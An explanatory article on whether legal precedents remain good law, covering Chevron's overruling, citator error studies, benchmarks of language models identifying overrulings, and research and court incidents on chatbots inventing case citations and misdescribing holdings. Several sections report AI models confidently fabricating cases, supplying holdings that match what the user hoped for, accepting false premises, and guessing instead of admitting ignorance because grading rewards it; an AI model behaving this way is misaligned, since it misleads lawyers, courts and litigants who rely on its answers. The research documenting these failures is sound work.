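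A court with the power to overrule a precedent does so in a different lawsuit, often decades later, by declaring that courts should no longer follow it. The Supreme Court overruled 232 of its own precedents between 1810 and 2020, an average of about one a year, according to the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*.

Many overrulings are partial. One opinion may decide several points of law, and a later court may reject only one of them and leave the others as good law. LexisNexis, which sells the citator Shepard's, tells customers that courts rarely overrule a case on every point and often rely on the sound parts of overruled cases.

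A legislature can also displace a court's decision by amending the statute that the court interpreted. The court's reading then no longer governs new conduct. A search of later opinions may not reveal the change, because no judge need have criticized the decision.

The hardest precedents to classify are those that later decisions narrow or stop applying until little is left, without any court expressly overruling them. This is one reason lists of overruled cases differ. The GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), an official list, warns that some overrulings "must be deduced from the principles of related cases" and that opinions on them will vary. Shepard's labels such cases "abrogated", which LexisNexis' *Shepards Editorial Phrases Alphabetical List* applies to a case that a later ruling has overruled or departed from "effectively, but not explicitly".

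### Chevron before and after June 2024

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether an Environmental Protection Agency regulation was consistent with the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. It set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

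Forty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court discarded the test in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 28, 2024), writing that "Chevron is overruled." Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give the agency's view careful attention.

Suppose a company asks an AI whether a new agency rule is lawful, and the rule rests on a debatable reading of an ambiguous statute. An AI that relies on *Chevron* will answer that a court must uphold the rule if the reading is permissible. That answer is too favorable to the agency, because a court today would look for the best reading of the statute and might reject the agency's.

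A model could pick up the stale answer from court opinions. By 2024, federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Those opinions are still in the databases, and the ones that applied the test still describe it as binding. *Loper Bright*, which abolished the test, also restates its two steps in detail, so a search for the test can retrieve that passage. As with Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia articles, the number of old copies may lead a model to give the outdated answer. *Chevron* is still probably one of the easier cases, because its overruling made national news. When a state's highest court overrules an old decision about leases, the only coverage available to a model may be a few law-firm newsletters.

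A model can also treat a precedent as overruled too early. By 2023, the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, and several justices had attacked it in print. But the lower courts, which the Court's opinion describes as "bound by even our crumbling precedents", kept applying it. A federal district court still had to follow *Chevron* in 2023, and a model that took the justices' criticism as a sign that it no longer applied would have got this wrong.

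The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 but wrote that it was not calling into question earlier cases that had used the test, so "*Chevron* is no longer good law" is only partly true. Those cases' holdings that particular agency actions are lawful, "including the Clean Air Act holding of Chevron itself", keep the protection that courts give to settled readings of statutes. A party who wants to undo one of those holdings must argue more than that the judges relied on *Chevron*. People with legal training have trouble with this too. Contributors to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argue that some federal agencies are misapplying the Court's caveats. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), an article published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, still treats how strongly the older holdings bind as an unresolved question.

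In *Loper Bright*, the Court vacated two appeals courts' judgments about a federal fisheries rule and sent the cases back without deciding whether the rule was lawful. An AI that reports that the Court struck down the rule therefore misstates the holding. The Court vacated those judgments even though both appeals courts had applied *Chevron* while it was binding, so an overruling can govern a dispute that began before it. An amended statute usually doesn't govern earlier disputes, so a model that learned to pick the law in force on the date of the act could pick the wrong precedent.

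### How citators work, and how often they err

Lawyers check whether a case still stands by looking it up in a citator, which lists later decisions that cite the case and labels how each one treated it. The three main American citators are Shepard's, Westlaw's KeyCite, and Bloomberg Law's BCite.

*Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) explains the labels used by Shepard's and KeyCite, which combine a colored symbol with a phrase. The phrases in Shepard's come from a fixed, ranked list. "Overruled in part by" gets a red hexagon, "questioned by" an orange box with a Q, and "criticized by" or "distinguished by" a yellow triangle. A court distinguishes a case when it finds that the case doesn't apply because the facts differ or call for another rule, which barely weakens the precedent. KeyCite used red and yellow flags with phrases drawn from the language of the opinions, and Westlaw's guide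 did not define them.

*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports that legal editors at all three companies analyze the later decisions. When Kirschenfeld wrote, it was less clear how much they left to software. He mentions that an earlier researcher had assumed people chose the phrases in Shepard's and an algorithm chose those in KeyCite, but notes that nobody had verified this. Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, a smaller service, was openly automatic. It searched opinions for the stock phrases that lawyers add to a citation when a case has lost force.

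One of Kirschenfeld's examples is *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 federal appeals decision. Shepard's listed its most negative treatment as "criticized by" and KeyCite listed it as "declined to follow by", both in yellow and both pointing to the same later case. Bad Law Bot, using a plain text search, found a different opinion that cited *Mulhall* as "overruled on other grounds" by a 2003 decision. The leading labels on the two larger services did not show this overruling. A lawyer might still be safe, however, relying on *Mulhall* for a point that the 2003 decision did not overrule.

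Kirschenfeld compared the two large services on 116 cases, and they agreed on the most negative later decision in 31 of them. He warns against reading this as a measure of reliability, because he left out every case with a reversal or other negative ruling in the same lawsuit, where he expected more agreement, and because Shepard's doesn't officially name a most negative decision.

Paul Hellyer's 2018 comparison of three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, is a better guide to errors. He took 357 pairs of a case and a later decision citing it, each labeled negative by at least one service, and read the opinions to see which labels were right. All three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs, or 15 percent. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed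 the study for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, highlights four cases in it that the Supreme Court had later overruled. Every service mislabeled at least one of the four, and one service mislabeled three. Such a mistake can lead to wrong labels on other entries.

The sample overstates how often the citators disagree, since it leaves out the many citations that all three treated as harmless. It also leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed, so it can't be used to calculate a full error rate. Hellyer noted that many of the complete omissions involved unpublished opinions, which matter less in practice. In November 2025 LexisNexis, which publishes Shepard's, issued a newer comparison, *Study Confirms Shepard’s® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®*. As its title indicates, it compares the amount of analysis, not how much of that analysis is correct.

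A wrong flag on a precedent does less harm to a lawyer who reads the later decision behind it. Vanderbilt University Library tells its users to read that decision, because the flag may concern a different issue from the one they are researching. Software that relies on the flag alone will reject some precedents that are still good law and keep others that have been overruled.

### Finding the overruled case in a supplied opinion

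Could a language model read the later decision itself? Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this in the most favorable conditions. They took 236 Supreme Court overrulings from a list in the *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work that Congress's research service maintains. The list includes an overruling only if a majority of the Court stated it explicitly. The researchers gave each model the full text of the overruling decision, including any concurrences and dissents, and set three tasks:

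1. Name the case or cases that this decision overruled.
2. Answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether this decision overruled a named earlier case. The right answer was always "true".
3. Answer the same question with the two cases swapped, so that the older case supposedly overruled the newer one. The right answer was always "false".

The supplied text contained the answer, so the test measures reading, unlike tests that ask a chatbot to recall the year of an overruling. Memory may still have helped with famous cases. The opinions have a median length of 17,607 words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers to the first task. On a tenth of those answers, its grades matched a human expert's 98 percent of the time. A model got credit only if it named every overruled case.

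| Model | Named the overruled case(s) | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The wrong names fall into a few types. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions on evidence about murder victims, and a model named only one of them. For *Garland v. Washington* (1914), one response named a case that the opinion mentions but doesn't overrule. Gemini Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which the opinion doesn't mention and which the Court decided eleven years after *Garland*. Yet Gemini Flash-Lite rejected nearly all the swapped questions, so it could tell that an older case can't overrule a newer one when the question named both.

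On the second task, GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times and wrongly denied 55 real overrulings, while Gemini Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly denied only 5. When Gemini Pro gave a definite answer, it was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 has the higher score, but its 55 denials are the worst errors in the comparison for someone about to rely on a precedent. A user who believes a denial will think the precedent still stands, whereas a careful user who gets "unknown" will check the opinion.

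Neither yes-or-no task measures how often a model wrongly flags a precedent as overruled when it was only criticized or distinguished. A program that always answered "true" would score 100 percent on the second task, and one that always answered "false" would do so on the third. Qwen3 almost never answered "true", even to the genuine questions, so its high score on the swapped ones is weak evidence of how well it reads.

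Zhang and colleagues also divided the first task by the date of the overruling decision.

| Model | 1810–1881 (17 cases) | 1882–1953 (65 cases) | 1954–2025 (154 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.3% | 53.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.6% | 24.6% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

They attribute the decline to archaic terms, older habits of citation and training text that is mostly modern. GPT-5's decline is large, and the gap between the two later periods is based on enough cases to be convincing. The decline is much weaker for Gemini Pro, which solved 11 of the 17 oldest cases and would have solved about 13 at its modern rate, so old language evidently doesn't prevent every model from solving these cases. Another possible explanation for GPT-5's results is that it had memorized more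 of the modern overrulings, which commentators discuss far more often, and so relied less on the supplied text.

### The near-zero scores

Context limits, the caps on how much text a model can take in at once, don't explain why Qwen3 and Gemini Flash-Lite named almost no overruled cases. An opinion of median length is perhaps 23,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues list limits of 262,144 tokens for Qwen3 and a million for Flash-Lite. GPT-5 was one of the two best models despite having the smallest limit on their list, 128,000 tokens, which the longest opinion in the set, at 116,455 words, would probably exceed. A model can still miss a sentence deep in a text that fits within its limit. Scores by opinion length would help show whether that happened here, but the published breakdown is by era.

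The format of the questions is a more likely cause of at least some failures. Gemini Pro named the right case in 173 opinions but confirmed the overruling in only 100. So in at least 73 opinions, it identified the overruled case when asked an open question but did not confirm the overruling when it could answer "unknown". For Gemini Flash, the corresponding number is at least 64. The models could find the answer in these opinions, so something about the second question caused the failures.

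That doesn't account for Qwen3, which failed at both. It succeeded on the swapped questions, so it probably could produce a reply in the required form. All the models except GPT-5 ran with nearly all randomness turned off, and each task had a single basic wording. Without a second wording or setting for comparison, the results don't show whether a model reads badly or the setup handicapped it.

Demir and Canbaz varied the prompt in a test built from Hellyer's data. They dropped the pairs on which experts might reasonably disagree, found the text of 239 later decisions, and asked four models to sort the treatments into five groups, from "neutral citation" to "invalidated". Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered a smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy from 69 to 53 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 76 to 70, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 70 to 73. Changes of that size are a reason to distrust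 any score from a single prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 79 percent without examples. But a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 percent, because that answer was accepted for 156 of the 239 pairs. The score on precedents that had lost their force altogether matters more, because these are the most important ones for a citator to flag. Flash caught 21 of 30 and raised 4 false alarms.

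Demir and Canbaz also look at individual mistakes. In one, a court corrected a claimant who had read the precedent *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and the model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail*. Other answers counted as errors are defensible. When one court called the results of a precedent "unintended and inequitable" and refused to follow it, the model classified the precedent as criticized, while the answer key classified it as limited. To reflect such differences, the researchers also scored errors by severity, so that mistaking an invalidated case for a neutral citation counts four times as much as mistaking it for a criticized one. It is unclear whether the model received only the relevant paragraphs or the entire opinion, which would be a much harder reading task, because the paper describes the input both ways.

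The subject most lacks results on newer models. Demir and Canbaz published in May 2026, but their models, like those of Zhang and colleagues, date from 2025. A third benchmark, *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, January 2026), used the even older GPT-4o. It presented claims about the law in everyday language and asked the model whether Supreme Court decisions supported, refuted or had overruled them. GPT-4o was right on 60.0 percent of 500 claims from memory and 57.4 percent with web search. Answering "supported" every time would have been right on 56 percent. Accuracy fell with search partly because it brought up cases outside the list that the test accepted, so the drop is weak evidence about search in general.

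*CaseFacts* identifies overruled precedents by a method that can confuse overruling with reversal. It used a language model to look for contradictions between claims from different cases, then checked whether the newer case had ended in an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded". Those words describe what the Court did to the lower court's judgment, not to its own precedent. In *Payne*, for example, the Court affirmed the lower court's judgment and overruled two precedents in the same opinion. Human reviewers accepted 74 percent of the claims labeled overruled, compared with about 90 percent of the others.

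### What a model would need to do a citator's work

All these tests either give the model the later decision or depend on a fixed set of cases. A citator has to find the later decision first. A careful reading of one opinion can prove that a precedent has been overruled, but proving that a case is still good law takes a complete and current collection, because the citator has to establish that no overruling decision exists.

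Free collections of case law are incomplete. Demir and Canbaz looked for 329 later decisions in CourtListener, a free public database, and retrieved 239. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had the same problem when they built AI agents to check citations in legal briefs. They note that these gaps also disadvantage people who can't pay for a commercial database. Their agents looked for five kinds of error, including invented cases and misquotations. None of the five covers a real, accurately described case that a later court has overruled, so a brief could pass every check and still rely on such a case.

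With the documents in hand, a model must work out which courts bind which. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, write this part down precisely, using the civil courts of England and Wales as their example. Let s be a new case before court c, and s′ an earlier case from court c′. Then s′ can bind s only if

s′ R s, s′ <ₜ s and c′ B c

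A case is binding precedent for a new one only if it is relevant, was decided earlier, and came from a court whose decisions bind the court now deciding. It stops being binding if a court with the power to overrule it has since ruled the other way. A higher court can always overrule a lower court's decisions, and a court can overrule its own unless it is bound to follow them.

Software could apply these conditions without error once someone had filled them in. But the logic takes R, the relation of relevance, as given, and deciding whether an old case is relevant to a new one is most of a lawyer's work. An American version would also need a stricter test for overruling. In this logic, a contrary ruling is enough to overrule a precedent, but American lower courts kept following *Chevron* for eight years after the Supreme Court last deferred under it.

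The record would have to track individual points of law, because a single flag on a whole case can't show that *Chevron*'s test was overruled but its holding on the Clean Air Act still stands. It would also have to include statutes, because Congress can displace a ruling too. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't mark such rulings as overruled.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* calls the automatic detection of overturned cases an unresolved problem. The developers considered letting defenders search all state and federal case law but judged it too unreliable without information on which cases were still good law. Their tool therefore searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives instead, and these include alerts about overturned cases.

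## Invented cases and false holdings from general chatbots

A chatbot answering from memory may cite a case that no court ever decided, or cite a real case for a ruling the court never made. An overruled precedent, by contrast, is a real case, and anyone who looks it up can find out that it was overruled.

### How a model invents a citation

Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The parts are the name of the case, volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series, a starting page, the pages that supposedly matter, the court (the federal appeals court that covers New York) and the year. The volume and page are real, but they belong to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

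Suppose a user asks for a ruling that limits grand jury subpoenas. A model could arrive at such a citation like this:

1. The question and the half-written answer make a citation the likeliest thing to come next, because legal writing almost always has one at this point.
2. The model generates a name. Plenty of real cases about subpoenas have names of this form, so the name is probable whether or not the training text contained a suitable case.
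3. It generates a volume number. For a famous case, the training text repeated one number so often that this number gets nearly all the probability. For an obscure case the probability spreads over many numbers, and the model still outputs one of them.
4. The page, court and year follow. The model predicts each from everything before it, so they tend to fit the name and one another.
5. The model describes the ruling. Its best guide to the wording is the user's question, so the case often turns out to say what the user hoped for.

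A general chatbot learns the format of a legal citation easily because millions of citations share it, but the numbers are arbitrary, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help the model predict those in another citation. No step compares the citation it writes with a list of real cases. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent invented citations, because the model then picks the most likely volume number even if its probability is only 3 percent.

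A chatbot may repeat a case it invented earlier in a conversation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a multi-turn test of chatbots, found that 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. The model's earlier answers are part of its input when it writes a new one, and nothing marks them as unreliable.

Chatbots make more errors about obscure cases than famous ones because fewer documents repeat the details of obscure cases. In an experiment outside law, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about made-up artworks and research papers, and about real ones that few people have heard of. The models were more likely to decline when the item was made up and gave more false answers when it was real. The researchers suggest that a little-known item leaves just enough trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile. If the same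 holds for law, models are more likely to give false answers about a district court decision that two later opinions mention than about an invented case.

### Facts that appear only once

A model that predicts text well may inevitably get some facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a version of this for calibrated models and arbitrary facts, which are facts that can't be worked out from other facts. In the paper, a model is calibrated if the information it generates with a given probability appears about that often in real text.

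The proof uses an old statistical result. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear exactly once, then about 20 percent of the birthdays in new text will be missing from the sample. A calibrated model trained on the sample must therefore assign about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays that weren't in it. The sample doesn't show which of these are true, and 364 dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements.

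In the precise version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| ÷ |possible hallucinations| − 7 ÷ √n

MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, and n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny when there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and the last is tiny when the training set is large. The proof assumes error-free training text, so mistakes in real text should raise the rate.

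The theorem probably doesn't explain why models invent case citations, even though citations look like exactly this kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala say that it gives no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, since most publications appear many times in a large body of text. The same should hold for any court decision that later courts have cited. Models may invent such references because they have limited capacity and must encode a great deal besides titles. The theorem fits better for decisions that have attracted no attention, or for details of a ruling that appear only in the opinion itself.

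A later paper by an overlapping team, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extends the argument beyond facts seen once. It compares generating statements with the easier job of sorting valid statements from errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of statements that the model's own probabilities would misclassify in a mix that is half valid and half erroneous. V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. If the last two terms are small, a model whose probabilities misclassify 15 percent of the mix will produce errors at least 30 percent of the time.

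Both results concern base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Neither shows that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, but it would predict text badly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this trade-off, and hallucination fell when the researchers deliberately miscalibrated a model to favor well-learned facts.

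*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model, however much it is trained, can match the truth on every possible input. The program that says "I don't know" is also an answer to this limit, because a model that may decline doesn't have to match the truth on every input.

### Why guessing pays

Developers train models in a second stage partly to stop them from confidently stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive this stage because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gets a higher score on average by guessing than by declining to answer, even if its guess has only a 1 percent chance of being right. Of ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't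 know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They want tests to announce a penalty for wrong answers.

Human feedback can also encourage fabrication. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

This explains why a developer chasing high scores would end up with a model that guesses, but not how much of the fabrication in legal answers comes from that incentive. The evidence on training is mixed. Lou and Shin cite a finding that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at declining questions they should decline. Fan and colleagues saw the opposite in one family of models, where GPT-5.2 declined more often with its reasoning mode on, especially on little-known subjects. Giving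 a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a refusal when the search finds nothing useful.

### The 2024 study of federal case law

*Large Legal Fictions*, by Dahl and colleagues, was the first study to systematically measure these errors in law. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. All four models date from 2023, so the error rates are outdated, but the kinds of cases they got wrong are still informative.

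The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the federal courts, spread evenly over the years and, for the lower courts, over the country. They put more than 800,000 queries to the four models across 14 tasks. The simplest tasks were to say whether a case exists and to name its court, citation and author. Harder ones were to give a case's outcome, the year it was overruled, a quotation from the opinion and a case the opinion cites. The hardest were to say whether two cases agree and to state a case's facts, procedural background, later history, core legal question and central holding.

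The researchers took the right answers for nine of the tasks from databases, so the error rate was the share of replies that didn't match. Refusals didn't count as errors. For the last five tasks, which had no answer key, they asked each question twice at a temperature of one, which lets the replies vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies contradicted each other. Contradictory replies can't both be right, so every contradiction proves an error. This method misses falsehoods that a model repeats, so the resulting rates are minimums. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the replies about central holdings by hand and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

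On the questions with an answer key, the overall hallucination rate ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The figures in the last row are minimums.

| What GPT-4 had to give | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court that decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| The citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| The author of the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
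| A case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| The central holding | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The zero in the first row required no knowledge of the case, because the citation in the question already showed that it was from the Supreme Court. Across all the tasks with an answer key, errors were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. The row for citations shows the opposite pattern, possibly because GPT-4 declined to answer more often and the scoring counts a refusal as no error.

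Refusals probably also explain the strangest numbers in the study. When GPT-3.5 was asked to quote from a district court opinion, its error rate was 0 percent with no sample answers in the prompt and 100 percent with a few. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.1 to 74 percent. The models can't have memorized thousands of opinions and then forgotten them when shown samples, so presumably they declined to answer until the samples led them to make something up. That fits the argument about guessing, since the samples changed only the apparent demand for an answer, not what the models knew.

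The researchers ranked Supreme Court cases by their prominence in the network of citations, and for every model except Llama 2, errors dropped sharply above the 90th percentile. Errors were most common for the Court's oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the circuits that include California, New York and Pennsylvania. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so prominence can't be the whole explanation. When the models named the wrong author for an opinion, they also tended to favor a few names. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice.

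Dahl and colleagues tested whether the models could determine if two Supreme Court cases agree, using 5,000 pairs of cases and taking the correct answers from the citator Shepard's. The models were wrong 45 to 50 percent of the time, little or no better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Working out how one precedent bears on another is much closer to judging whether an act is lawful than recalling who wrote an opinion is.

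Some questions contained a false premise. The researchers asked about dissents that the named judge never wrote, and for the year in which a case was overruled when no court had overruled it. GPT-4 answered as if the premise were true for 69 percent of the false Supreme Court dissents and 53 percent of the false overrulings. PaLM 2 did so for 99 and 100 percent. Llama 2 rarely did, but often only because it answered that a real case or justice did not exist. People without legal training often ask questions with false premises. Someone who asks which court legalized secret recording in Oregon assumes that one did, and a model of this kind might supply a court, a case and a year.

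Dahl and colleagues also measured whether the models were more consistent when they were right. They took ten replies to each question at a temperature of one and used the share that agreed with the model's reply at temperature zero as its confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

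ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. PaLM 2 scored 0.057, GPT-3.5 0.099, GPT-4 0.190 and Llama 2 0.421, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did. A model with a low score may still not be useful. Without sample answers, PaLM 2 got every district court citation wrong, yet its calibration error was just 0.002 because its ten replies almost never agreed. A user who sees only one reply can't see that disagreement and so isn't warned by it.

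The study shows that these models had learned very little about most individual cases and usually answered anyway. The 58 percent figure is not the chance that a 2023 chatbot gave wrong legal advice. A model could fail to name the author of an obscure 1910 opinion, which few people need to know, and still describe the elements of theft correctly.

### Newer models, with and without search

Outright invention has become much rarer. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, spanning late 2023 to late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. A citation counted as false if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57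 percent for GPT-5.1.

If 6.57 percent of citations are false and the errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has about a 64 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. At 1.23 percent, the chance is 17 percent. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which raises the risk further. Their use of less famous cases may partly explain GPT-5.1's error rate, but it can't fully explain it, because the GPT-4o versions cited the most obscure cases and still had the lowest error rates.

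Errors are still common under a stricter measure. Fan and colleagues took legal questions from bar exams and similar sources and told models to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim failed if the source was wrong or didn't support it. GPT-5 failed on 52.8 percent of claims without its reasoning mode and 46.9 percent with it. For the newer GPT-5.2, the rates were 46.4 and 33.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 44.8 percent.

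Web search helped much less on legal questions than on questions about scientific research. On legal questions, it lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 to 33.0 percent, while the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent. That rise is probably noise, since changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned moved its rate between 25.7 and 33.5 percent. On research questions, search cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 84.0 to 29.6 percent. The reason for the difference is unclear. Some of the failures may be mistakes by the grader, which was itself a language model. In a check on answers about research papers, its judgments of whether a source supported a claim matched people's 88 percent of the time.

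These rates can't be compared with the 58 percent from 2023 to measure progress, because Dahl and colleagues asked about random cases and scored whole answers, while Fan and colleagues asked general legal questions and scored individual claims. Within each study, newer or larger models mostly did better.

The most recent results, in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), concern false holdings. Demir took passages from court opinions that cite a case and briefly describe its holding, removed the description, and had models pick it out from five candidates. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 88.2 percent of the time. Demir then replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these". On those 1,670 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong holding 37.8 percent of the time, and the much older GPT-4o-mini did so 85.6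 percent of the time. The other four chatbot models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, fell in between.

That is a clear improvement over the older model, but it still means a false holding in more than a third of the questions that offered no correct one. Demir tested small, cheap models with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

### From Mata v. Avianca to the Georgia Supreme Court

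Courts began to notice the problem in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line appeals courts have since quoted to other lawyers. Invented citations are older than chatbots. Liu and colleagues found one discussed in a federal case in Puerto Rico in 2009.

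Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started a public database of such incidents in April 2025. To get in, a decision must normally find or imply that someone relied on material that an AI had hallucinated. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some judicial decisions where AI use is only alleged. Several published snapshots show how the database has grown:

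| Date | Entries | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | about 90% of them written in 2025 |
| May 8, 2026 | 1,398 | |
| October 12, 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 in the United States |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | 1,264 from 2026 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the third from the software vendor Vaquill (2026), the fourth from Demir, and the last from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most entries involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a separate British list, reached 100 cases in October, including some that are only suspected.

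In June 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that the number of affected filings was growing steadily. The total is still growing, but new incidents seem to have become less frequent. Robert reports 462 new incidents in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Late discoveries may explain part of the decline. At the end of December 2025, the database listed 712 decisions. By October 2026, it held 939 decisions from before 2026, so almost a quarter of them came to light later. Decisions from the third quarter of 2026 have had less time to be found than those from the first.

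Judges have made the same mistake as lawyers. In July 2025 two federal district judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as made-up quotations. Both later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a member of their staff had used AI in preparing the order.

The database names both the prosecutor and the judge as sources of AI material in *Payne v. State*, which the Georgia Supreme Court decided on May 5, 2026. It counts two invented cases and two misdescribed ones. The court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back, and the penalties included a six-month ban on appearing before it. Two weeks earlier, a court in Québec had annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. guestposter's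 blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that traces the precedent to an AI answer in an internet search.

### Real cases, wrongly described

An invented case is easier to catch than a false holding. CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, has a tool that compares a citation with more than 18 million others and flags it if there is no match. To catch a false holding, somebody has to read the opinion and check whether the court held what the brief claims.

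Liu and colleagues give the example of a brief in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a federal case in Pennsylvania. The brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real state decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the decision contains no such ruling. A reader who checked only that *Blackwell* exists and comes from the right court would have missed the error.

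*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the plaintiffs' side revised a brief with an AI tool. The defendants pointed out quotations that appeared in none of the cited cases. The lawyer's corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided.

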